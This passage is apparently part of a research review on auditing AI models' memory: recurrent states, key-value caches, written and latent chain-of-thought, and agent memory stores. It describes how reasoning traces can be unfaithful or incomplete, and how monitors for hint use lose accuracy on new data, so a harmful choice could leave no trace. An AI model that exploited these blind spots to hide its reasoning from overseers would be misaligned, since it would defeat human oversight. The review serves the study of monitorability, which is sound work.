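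They also warn that a software fault could spoil this kind of audit. Much of the public code for hybrid models silently ignores a restored recurrent state when the question arrives as several tokens at once. The model then runs as if the state were blank, and an inspector might conclude that the state held nothing. In one model, replacing the state with zeros made no difference to the output until the researchers fed in the question one token at a time.

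### What a write fixes in advance

These methods come closest to passing the first test for a separate audit, which is reading the memory's content. An inspector who logs each write knows exactly what the model added to the matrix, and in a simple recall task can use the model's weights to translate even the accumulated matrix into facts. Both approaches depend on the model that produced the memory. Editing the memory can also work, but replacing the entire state worked most reliably, while smaller edits worked in some models and failed in others.

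Predicting a write's effect is harder because it depends on text that hasn't arrived yet. In Gated DeltaNet, later gates and writes can only shrink an earlier write's contribution to the matrix, so an inspector can calculate a ceiling on its direct effect as soon as the write happens. The actual contribution depends on a query the model has not yet computed. In the two-dimensional example, the last write added the error (5, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8). With no further fading or erasing, it contributes (5, 0) to the output if the next query equals that key, (3, 0) if the query is (1, 0), and nothing if the query is (0.8, −0.6). The ceiling applies only to the matrix's raw output, which later layers can amplify.

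## Written reasoning as a model's working memory

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text enters the context window as the model writes it, so it can serve as a scratchpad. People can read it without a probe or a codebook, which makes it the most tempting kind of memory to audit apart from the policy.

### How a transformer reuses its own text

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes a query, a key and a value for the token, as the models with a matrix memory do. To process a new token, the layer compares the token's query q with all the stored keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

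o = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. If q·k/√d is 3 for one earlier token and 0 for another, their weights are 95% and 5%. The key-value cache holds the keys and values of all the tokens so far. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, its purpose is to save the model from recomputing them each time it produces a token.

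For a fixed model, the cache holds no information beyond the text. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that each key and value is a deterministic function of the tokens up to that point. The model looks up each token's first vector in a fixed table. At each layer, fixed weights turn the vectors into keys and values, and then into the vectors for the next layer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with and without the cache, always choosing the most probable token, and got identical text. In one of these models, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token, though each token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

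In practice the match is not quite exact. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that with 16-bit numbers, cached and recomputed runs add the same quantities in a different order, so they round differently and can produce different tokens. When two options are almost tied, the text may therefore not determine what a model does.

A passage's cached keys and values also depend on the text before it. When a system caches several chunks separately and then joins them, the keys and values differ from those computed from the full text, and *DARIC* (2026) reports that the difference grows with the number of chunks.

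The text is thus a complete record of a transformer's state only when combined with the weights. Two models with different weights compute different caches from the same text and can take different actions. An inspector also needs the text that the model actually receives, which may differ from the log. For example, the standard chat formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 delete earlier reasoning from the prompt before each new turn. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) points out that later computation may also ignore reasoning that remains in the prompt.

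### Generating reasoning and keeping it

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a small task to find out how an agent's actions depend on its reasoning. The agent manages three log files and a report. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone and finish with the report locked. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job picks a random file and unlocks it if it was locked, or locks it if it was unlocked. A message names the file but not its new setting. The agent can check a file's lock, but this uses one of its eight turns. All messages and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent can always work out from them which files are locked.

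The researchers used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open models that can either reason first or answer directly with the same weights. They could therefore vary whether the model reasoned before each command independently of how much of its earlier output stayed in the prompt. The table shows the violation rate, which is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the logs folder that targeted a locked file.

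| Before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in the standard task, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining the reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In episodes with sixteen turns and seven lock changes, generating reasoning lowered the rate by 24.0 points and retaining it lowered the rate by another 2.8 points, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

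Violation rates understate the effect of the old reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per turn without its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 with it, so the old text replaced some of the new. With its earlier reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task in 65% of episodes, compared with 53% without it, and more often left the report locked at the end. Memory also matters less in this task than it would in many real agents, because the full history stays in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that retained reasoning may matter more when software removes or summarises older messages.

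Earlier text also mattered more when the agent did no new reasoning. In 400 saved decisions per model, keeping the earlier replies and reasoning reduced violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B achieved this partly by doing less, making 24 safe moves of log files compared with 67 when it reasoned without any retained notes.

### Notes that go out of date

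A note records the state at the time of writing, so a later event can make it wrong. For each model, the researchers selected 75 situations in which an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked. They compared the model's next command with and without a new message announcing that the file's lock had switched.

Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 of the 75 cases when the note was still correct and in 31 when the switch had made it wrong, and all 31 of those moves were unsafe. Removing the notes and keeping only the commands cut the unsafe moves to 10, so the outdated notes made this agent more dangerous. Qwen3.5-9B went from 33 moves to 17.

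With fresh reasoning, the agents responded much more to the switch. Qwen3-8B's mistaken moves fell from 52 to 21, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 40 to 1. In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the written reasoning included the conclusion that the file was unlocked. The file had also switched earlier in the episode, and the model seems to have confused the two switches. When each announcement was labelled with the command it followed, errors of this kind fell from 26 to 13 in a rerun.

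In these 21 cases, the agent wrote down the false conclusion before acting on it, so an inspector could have exposed it by replaying the messages. The 31 outdated notes are harder to handle because each note and the message that contradicts it are both in memory, and an inspector cannot tell which will determine the action without knowing something about the policy, including whether it reasons before it acts.

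### What the action takes from the trace

Reasoning might help only because it gives the model more computation before it acts. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and placed different texts before the command. The table shows how many of the attempted moves and deletions were unsafe.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
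| Dots, one for each token of the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots made no clear difference, so extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit. With the correct table in the prompt, both models could answer questions about the locks almost perfectly. The share of unsafe attempts fell, but the number of violations did not, because the agents moved more files. Qwen3-8B made 18 file checks instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79, often for files that the table listed as locked. Verifying the table would have confirmed that the memory was accurate without revealing that the policy was unsafe.

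In another test, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, let the model reason about each version, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. When the reasoning was kept the same, changing the history affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, as did gpt-oss-20b in the grid world, where its next move followed the swapped reasoning.

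The swap also worked on Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had switched once since the start, with 39 unsafe moves in 122 pairs. It had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B in that setting, because the model rarely moved the file whichever reasoning it received.

Editing single statements had much less effect on the models' actions than swapping whole traces. The researchers reversed only the lock values stated in the reasoning, for example from "locked" to "unlocked". The edits changed the models' answers about the lock, but they changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B listed a file as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left it alone. By the end of a trace the model has usually written down what to do, and the command seems to follow that plan more than the facts behind it. The corridor agent similarly stored "turn left" instead of the treasure's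 location. Because the researchers edited the facts after the model had written its plan, the experiment cannot show whether those facts influenced the plan.

Inspectors could also ask the agent what it remembers. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered questions about the locks almost perfectly as long as the last stated value was still correct. After an odd number of switches, its answers favoured the outdated value and scored 0.28, where guessing scores 0.5. Its own reasoning raised the score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 with or without reasoning.

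Even when a model correctly answers a question about its history, the answer may not help predict its next command. The researchers gave a model the same history and then either asked about a lock or prompted for a command. They copied activations from the locked version of the prompt into the unlocked version, one layer and one group of tokens at a time, and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. For the command, the tokens of the history, excluding the word stating the lock, accounted for up to 57% of the difference in Qwen3-8B and 39% in Qwen3.5-9B. For the answer, the same tokens accounted for at most 19% and 6%, while the tokens of the question accounted for up to 72% and 75%. The two outputs therefore depend on different parts of the prompt, so asking an agent questions is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

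### Changing a number in a calculation

Arithmetic allows a more precise test, because a researcher can calculate what should follow from an edit. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) to multiply long numbers by writing out each digit and carry. They changed one number in the written working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

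In one example, the model was working out 8493 × 7. The first step was 3 × 7 = 21, so it wrote 1 and carried 2. The researchers changed the written carry to 4. The model used the new value in the next step, as a program would use a variable, and calculated 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65. Its final answer was 59471 instead of the correct 59451.

Edits to the written working carried through as predicted in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems. About half of the failures, 1,291 cases, were shortcuts that bypassed the edited number. For instance, when the model multiplied 7967 by 1000, it copied 7967 regardless of the carry in the written working. Most of the other failures were mistakes in combining or adding partial results, which do not show that the model bypassed the edited number.

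The same model also did well when Zhu and colleagues removed the explanatory words from its training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols. The calculation therefore does not need most of what helps a reader follow such a trace. The numbers matter, but the shortcuts show that even a number in the right place may have no effect. Such a number is like the spare copy in the corridor agent's memory, which predicted the turn but did not influence it.

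### When another model continues the trace

Written reasoning can also move between models, which hidden states generally cannot. If a second model can use the reasoning, at least some of what it says does not depend on the first model's private encoding. But the second model might just be copying the answer from the text.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities. They cut the reasoning of stronger models into ten segments and gave weaker models the first segment, then the first two, and so on. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other. Given the complete reasoning, the weaker models scored on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger ones on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

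When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the trace, so this was mostly answer extraction. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before that point. Some of these models could have solved the problem unaided, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at 494 partial traces that didn't reveal the answer but enabled a model to solve a problem it had failed alone. About half contained a general approach, such as an equation or a way to divide the problem into cases, and almost all the others contained concrete intermediate results.

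The balance depends on the task. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, even models that had to answer immediately gave 64.4% of their first correct answers before the trace revealed the answer. The receiving models probably already knew or could guess many of the answers. In logic puzzles with many blanks, models that had to answer immediately had seen an average of 82.8% of the solution by their first success, compared with 37.7% for models that could continue.

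*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a partial trace as the probability that a model reaches the correct answer from there, estimated from 128 continuations. The first 20% of a stronger model's trace was enough for a weaker model to start solving problems it had previously failed. Qwen3-0.6B benefited from the reasoning of both gpt-oss-20b and a larger Qwen model, but more from that of the Qwen model.

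Models still differ in how much they benefit from the same written reasoning. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) tested seven models on reasoning traces from four others. The receiving model reached the sender's conclusion on 96.6% of arithmetic questions and 80.5% of commonsense questions. Because the senders were instructed to end with their answer, some of this agreement may come from receivers copying the answer rather than following the reasoning. Correct traces fixed between 49% and 99% of the arithmetic errors that receivers had made on their own, depending on the receiver. The rate varied much less by sender, from 67% to 73%.

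Harm varied more with the sender. The researchers asked each sender to insert a fatal error into its own reasoning and leave out the final answer. On average, these altered traces misled receivers on 49.2% of the arithmetic questions the receivers had answered correctly, from 15% for traces by DeepSeek-R1-14B to 77% for traces by Phi4-Reasoning. Some traces may have confused receivers rather than persuaded them, because about a quarter of the altered traces on which the annotators agreed were incoherent.

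Transfer shows that a trace contains usable information, but not that the original model used it in the same way. A second model can complete a sensible argument that the first one wrote down but did not use. Notes that agents pass to each other across sessions raise the same problem.

### An effective trace can still be incomplete

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. The evidence so far is mixed. Mouseli and Moayedi showed that a trace can redirect an action, but they also cite Cox and colleagues (2026), who could sometimes decode the answer from a model's activations before the reasoning began. In those cases the model may be justifying an answer it has already reached.

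Bachmann and colleagues found correct answers that the preceding text did not support. In some traces, the probability of success stayed near zero until just before the end and then jumped. On closer reading, these were nearly always guesses. They made up 20% of the correct traces examined for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 10% for Qwen3-0.6B and none for Qwen3-32B. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long argument that did not reach an answer, guessed the correct one, 80, and wrote that the guess did not follow from the argument.

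Difficulty probably explains part of the variation. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers, and writing lets it feed intermediate results into the next pass. Zhu and colleagues' model began to struggle with three-digit by three-digit multiplication when it had to answer directly, but was nearly perfect when it wrote out its working. For problems like this, the model has to do much of the computation in the text. The shortcuts appeared in the easy steps, such as multiplying by 1. If this pattern holds more generally, a scratchpad is most informative about decisions the model cannot make in a single pass, and a harmful choice that takes little computation could leave no sign in it. More capable models may also need to write less. The experiments that swapped or edited a model's own reasoning used small open models, so they offer little guidance on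 how much the largest current models leave out.

A sceptic could accept all the swap experiments and still object that a trace can cause an action without containing everything that matters. A complete trace would have to satisfy

P(action | trace, everything else in the prompt) = P(action | trace).

The file-lock results come close to this for the most probable command, since changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. They do not satisfy it exactly. When Qwen3-8B had reasoning written for the locked version, changing the history from locked to unlocked raised the average log-probability of moving the file from −29.3 to −21.8. That makes the move about 1,800 times more likely, though still extremely unlikely. The history therefore affected the command without going through the written reasoning. This made almost no practical difference here, but a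 shift of that size could decide a closer choice. The experiment also varied only the lock on one file, so it does not show whether other information in the prompt might bypass the trace.

Even a trace that passed this test for every fact might not show why the model wrote it. Suppose beta.log and gamma.log are both unlocked, and an agent always picks the file whose name comes last alphabetically. It writes "gamma.log is unlocked, so I will move it". The statement is true, and swapping it for one about beta.log would change the command, but the alphabetical preference appears nowhere in the trace. The swap cannot reveal that preference because it only changes text the model has already written. Finding it would require renaming the files and running the policy again to generate new reasoning.

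## Reasoning kept in hidden vectors instead of text

Some language models carry their intermediate computation forward as hidden vectors instead of text, which researchers call latent reasoning. This takes fewer steps than writing the reasoning out, but it replaces a scratchpad that an inspector can read, though it can be incomplete, with a memory like a recurrent network's hidden state.

### Feeding a vector back as input

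When a model writes a token of reasoning, its last layer first produces a hidden vector h. The model scores every token in its vocabulary against h and picks one. It then looks up that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, and starts the next pass through its layers from there. Coconut and CODI, two widely studied latent designs, leave out the choice of a token:

written reasoning: next input = embedding of the chosen token

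latent reasoning: next input = g(h)

In Coconut, g passes h on unchanged, while CODI uses a small trained network for g. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes the full sequence. A special token starts the latent phase, the model feeds its vectors back a fixed number of times (six in the paper's experiments), and a second special token switches it back to text for the answer.

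Suppose a toy vocabulary has two tokens, "30" with the vector (1, 0) and "40" with the vector (0, 1), and h is (0.6, 0.5). The tokens' scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring token writes "30". Its next input is then (1, 0), which loses the 0.5 for "40", whereas a Coconut model's next input is h itself, which keeps both values.

When a model chooses a token, it reduces its hidden vector h to one entry in a vocabulary that people and other models can also read. A model that skips this step keeps everything in h, including information about the second-choice token, but it leaves no readable record, and a second model can't simply continue from its reasoning as it could from text. An inspector can recompute the vectors, since the prompt and weights still determine them, but this requires running the policy and yields only more vectors.

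Both designs learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes its reasoning, and training replaces all the written steps with vectors in stages. CODI trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes its reasoning, the student uses vectors, and training makes the student's internal state just before the answer more like the teacher's.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 Small model scored 41.6% with written reasoning, using an average of 31 tokens. CODI scored 42.2% with about 12 tokens and vectors, and Coconut scored 33.1% with about 9. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B, written reasoning scored 59.4%, CODI 56.0% and Coconut 35.7%.

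### Answers that survive without the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed their vectors by forcing them to answer after zero to five vectors. Two of the tasks, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, are logic puzzles about invented categories, with premises such as "every bompus is a wumpus". On these puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with six, while models that wrote their reasoning in text still needed 47 to 98% of it. GSM8K was the only task on which all the latent models needed at least some of their vectors.

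Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. But only Coconut had seen the correct reasoning steps in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used the same data to train models that could answer directly, with written reasoning, or with vectors. Coconut's advantage on the logic puzzles disappeared, and CODI's shrank to at most 0.4 percentage points.

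The same control also reduced the benefit in arithmetic. CODI on GPT-2 gained 5.9 points from its vectors, but in the other three combinations the effect ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.4. A model may therefore need its vectors because it was trained to answer only after them, even though similar training could have made it answer about as well without them.

### Decoding the steps of a sum

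On GSM8K, Dilgren and Wiegreffe scored each hidden vector against the model's vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a token, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. One problem asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. For Coconut on GPT-2, the lists contained 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, then 30 again, and finally 70.

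A search program worked backwards from the answer and checked whether the numbers in a correct solution appeared in earlier lists. Depending on the model, it found a complete solution for 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems and 24 to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. To check for chance matches, the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems, and the best of five random ones turned up only 2 to 8% of the time.

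The headline range comes from counting every number in the question as already found. Without this allowance, the rate was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but only 8 to 17% for the other three models, whose vectors generally held intermediate results without the numbers that produced them. The allowance is reasonable because the model can look back at the question, but it makes the test easy to pass on short problems. A correctly answered one-step problem passes automatically if the question contains both of its numbers, whatever the vectors hold.

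A second test worked without a known solution. The researchers guessed which calculation a vector represented, changed one of the calculation's numbers in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For example, if the question had 4 crosswords instead of 3, the vector that decoded to 30 should decode to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three.

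This shows that the vectors track the calculation, which a single reading cannot show. But a spare copy that the policy ignores, like the one in the corridor agent's memory, would track it too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational and do not claim that the models use the decoded steps.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make a stronger claim about models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: that a linear map can reconstruct textual reasoning steps from latent vectors. But the map predicts the hidden vector a model has at the end of a written step, not the text itself. Mapping raised the latent vectors' cosine similarity to that target by 0.61. If the targets share a large common component, as the Mamba sentence vectors did, a map that always returned something close to the average target could also produce a large gain. When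 the researchers scored the latent vectors directly against the vocabulary, the top token was correct 38% of the time.

### The same patterns in control models

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable patterns depend on latent reasoning at all. Their main control kept Coconut's format and staged training but replaced the hidden vectors fed back at the latent steps with fixed, learned vectors. Another control kept the feedback but drew 30% of its training updates from a stage other than the current one. They also inserted latent positions into a model trained only on written reasoning and into the original pretrained model, which had no training on the task.

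The table shows how often the decoded tokens included a correct intermediate result on GSM8K, and the accuracy with and without the latent steps.

| Model | GPT-2: decoded | GPT-2: accuracy with → without | Llama 1B: decoded | Llama 1B: accuracy with → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 0.4% | – | 30.7% | – |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | – | 27.4% | – |
| Fixed vectors, no feedback | 62.1% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
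| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% → 24.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

The decoding rate poorly predicts how much a model depends on its latent steps. On Llama, Coconut's vectors were more than twice as readable as CODI's, but removing them lowered each model's score by 21 points. On GPT-2, the model without feedback had the most readable vectors, but removing them lowered its score by only 5 points. Removing the latent steps even improved the GPT-2 model trained with mixed stages, possibly because it went back to writing out its reasoning, an ability its mixed training had preserved.

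The result for untrained models holds for Llama, where the original model's rate matches CODI's, but not for GPT-2, where the original model scored close to zero. The two Llama models also differ by position despite their similar averages. CODI's rate was 71.8% at its first position and under 2% at two others, while the original model's rate never exceeded 35%.

There is stronger evidence against the suggestion by Coconut's creators that its vectors explore several routes through a logic puzzle at once, as in breadth-first search, and gradually settle on the right one. Aswal and colleagues interrupted the models after each vector and measured which category they favoured next. For Coconut on GPT-2, that category was on a correct route in 63.8% of puzzles before the first vector and 92.9% after the fourth. The version without feedback went from 65.1% to 97.3%, so this rise does not require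 feedback. Removing the latent steps barely changed either model's accuracy on these puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also report that the category Coconut favours early on is already its final answer.

### Overwriting one vector

Removing every latent step shows whether a model needs them as a group. To test steps individually, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one step's vector with zeros, let the model recompute all the later ones, and checked whether the answer changed. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports these tests for Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

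On GSM8K, overwriting one step changed 10 to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect varied by step and was often largest at the middle steps. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. The researchers also tried five other ways of disturbing a vector in one CODI model, such as replacing it with an average, and found similar patterns across the steps.

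To follow the change through later steps, they measured the model's probabilities for the correct answer at each later step s, before and after overwriting step t:

W(t, s) = average of KL(pₛ ‖ pₛ after overwriting step t)

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For example, a shift from 90–10 to 50–50 on a two-way choice gives 0.37. The researchers drew the strongest link from each step as an arrow. For written reasoning, the arrows nearly formed a chain, and at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. For latent reasoning, many arrows skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last.

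Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that influence often bypasses intermediate steps. Their measurement can't fully establish this, because the later vectors are recomputed after an earlier one is changed and can pass the change along. In the crossword problem, erasing the 30 might disturb every later vector but affect the probability of "70" only at the end. The graph would show a long arrow even though the change had passed through every step. The researchers would have to hold the intermediate vectors fixed to isolate a direct route.

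Different interventions can also give conflicting evidence about how much a model relies on its latent vectors. Aswal and colleagues copied latent activations from a model's run on one problem into its run on another. For Coconut on GPT-2, this recovered much of the first problem's answer. For Coconut on Llama, it recovered almost nothing, although removing the latent steps had cut most of that model's accuracy. Removal may exaggerate the vectors' importance because it forces the model to answer in a different format from the one used at the end of its training.

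Coconut on GPT-2 did not need its hidden vectors on ProsQA, but strongly amplifying about a dozen of their 768 dimensions changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues therefore treat influence as a matter of degree. However, they amplified the dimensions by up to 100 times, so the result is better evidence of what the model can respond to than of what it normally uses.

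### Where the two sides disagree

Most of the findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that many vectors contain intermediate results that change correctly with the question. Aswal and colleagues show that such results can appear without feeding vectors back, and that their presence does not show how much the answer depends on them. The model without feedback still computes at its latent positions, so the numbers decoded there may be real intermediate results.

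The two sides appear to conflict over whether the steps come in order. Aswal and colleagues tested whether the first vector matches the first step, the second vector matches the second step, and so on. They found that the match declines quickly, and they take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. However, CODI on GPT-2 alternates between readable and almost unreadable vectors. An ordered record that used two vectors per step would fail their test, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search could still find it because the search allows gaps.

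Chang and colleagues describe latent vectors as faithful encodings of reasoning, but this is harder to reconcile with the interventions, including their own. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed only 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues still conclude that a plan was transferred, because the output moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. If the output could move only towards or away from that answer, this is no better than chance.

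The most direct way to test whether a model uses the content decoded from its vectors is to replace a vector that decodes to 30 with one that decodes to 40 and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 80. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a similar experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, who swapped activations in CODI on Llama and confirmed that the model needed the intermediate results its vectors held. So that model uses at least some of the decoded content on that kind of problem.

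### Detecting the use of a hint

An overseer may not need to reconstruct the reasoning if a monitor can detect a particular behaviour. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) added a sentence to each question in which the user suggests the correct answer. They counted a model as using the hint if it gave that answer with the hint but a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

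One study compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers directly, one that writes its reasoning, CODI, and SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that also trains each vector to match a written step. The models first had to be trained to use hints, because some did not do so on their own. One type of monitor was a language model trained to read the output, with the latent vectors translated into their nearest tokens. Another was a probe on the monitored model's activations at the answer.

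The table shows each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random case of hint use higher than a random case without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The arrows show the change from the dataset used to train the monitor to a new one. The first value in each pair is calculated from the reported change, so it may be off by 0.01.

| Model | Maths: text monitor | Maths: probe | Everyday questions: text monitor | Everyday questions: probe |
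|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. In maths, written reasoning often exposed the use of a hint because the answer contradicted the last calculation, which happened in 79% of cases with hint use and 4% of the others. For the everyday questions, the models could write plausible support for almost any answer, and a comparable mismatch occurred in 26% of cases with hint use and 7% of the others.

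The direct-answer model complicates this conclusion because it does no intermediate reasoning, yet the probe detected its hint use at least as well as CODI's. The probe may simply recognise questions the model could not have answered unaided. High scores on the answer's activations therefore don't show that a monitor can read latent reasoning. The translated vectors did help in maths, but monitors that relied on them lost more accuracy on new data than monitors of written reasoning did.

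### Small models taught from written steps

Most of these experiments use GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, or a Llama model with about 1 billion, and some results differ even between these two. For instance, Coconut with mixed training stages was far less readable on Llama than on GPT-2. Aswal and colleagues found that influential vectors changed in a more structured way from step to step on GPT-2, but this pattern did not clearly hold on Llama.

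Larger models may depend less on their latent steps. Li, Bai and colleagues found that fewer answers changed as model size increased, and the 10.7% that Chang and colleagues report for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters is also low. In Aswal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama models, removing the vectors changed whether the answer was correct on at least 25% of GSM8K problems for both Coconut and CODI. These studies used different training runs and measures, so size may not be the only cause.

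The way these models were trained also limits the conclusions about readability. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which encourages vectors that resemble words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their decoding method may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. They also cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that models trained from scratch to reason in vectors search in parallel on ProsQA, while models that start from an ordinary language model do not. Models with the same architecture can therefore use their vectors differently on the same task, depending on how they learned to reason.

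## Agent memory stores written by one model and read by another

Any language model can read notes in an external store because they are text, whereas hidden vectors are rarely useful to any model except the one that produced them. Companies usually keep the old notes when they upgrade their model, so the notes often outlast the model that wrote them. Some systems also send different steps of one task to different models. If a new model can use the old notes as well as the old model could, their meaning does not depend much on the policy that wrote them.

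### The life of a record

*MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory system designed to survive changes of model. In its example, a user tells an agent that a project's budget is 17, and later revises it to 18 and then 19. The store has to keep the first figure as well as the latest, because someone may still ask what the budget was at the start.

A record goes through four stages. First, a writer, usually a language model, decides which parts of the conversation to store and how to word them. The writer then maintains the store by adding, changing or deleting records as new information arrives. If it overwrites 17 with 18, the store no longer contains the answer to the question about the first budget. When a new question comes in, retrieval software ranks the records and copies a few into the context window. Many systems rank them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts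 with similar meanings close together. Finally, a reader, which may be a different model, uses the retrieved records to answer or act.

The writing model determines what the store retains, and retrieval determines which records reach the reading model. A stored record can therefore be correct and easy to understand but have no effect on the agent because it is never retrieved.

### Making memory part of the policy

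Many memory systems give a model fixed instructions about what to store. Reinforcement learning can instead treat each write to memory as one of the agent's actions and reward the agent based on later outcomes. If the same network also acts on the stored notes, writing them becomes part of its policy.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a single block of text, its internal state, for both reasoning and memory. Suppose the task is to find out who directed a film and when a bridge opened. At the start of the second turn, the context contains the task and the state, search query and search results from the first turn. The model writes a new state, such as "The director is Jane Doe. Next, find the bridge's opening year", followed by a new query. Software then deletes the old state, query and results, and adds the results of the new query.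 The model loses any information it left out of the new state, unless it can find that information again by searching.

In question-answering tasks, MEM1's reward depends on whether the final answer matches the correct one, with no separate reward for good notes. During training, a mask stops each token from drawing on text that was deleted before the model wrote that token, so the model learns under the same memory limit it will have in use. The resulting state mixes facts with plans and can keep a decision without the facts behind it, as with the corridor agent that stored "turn left".

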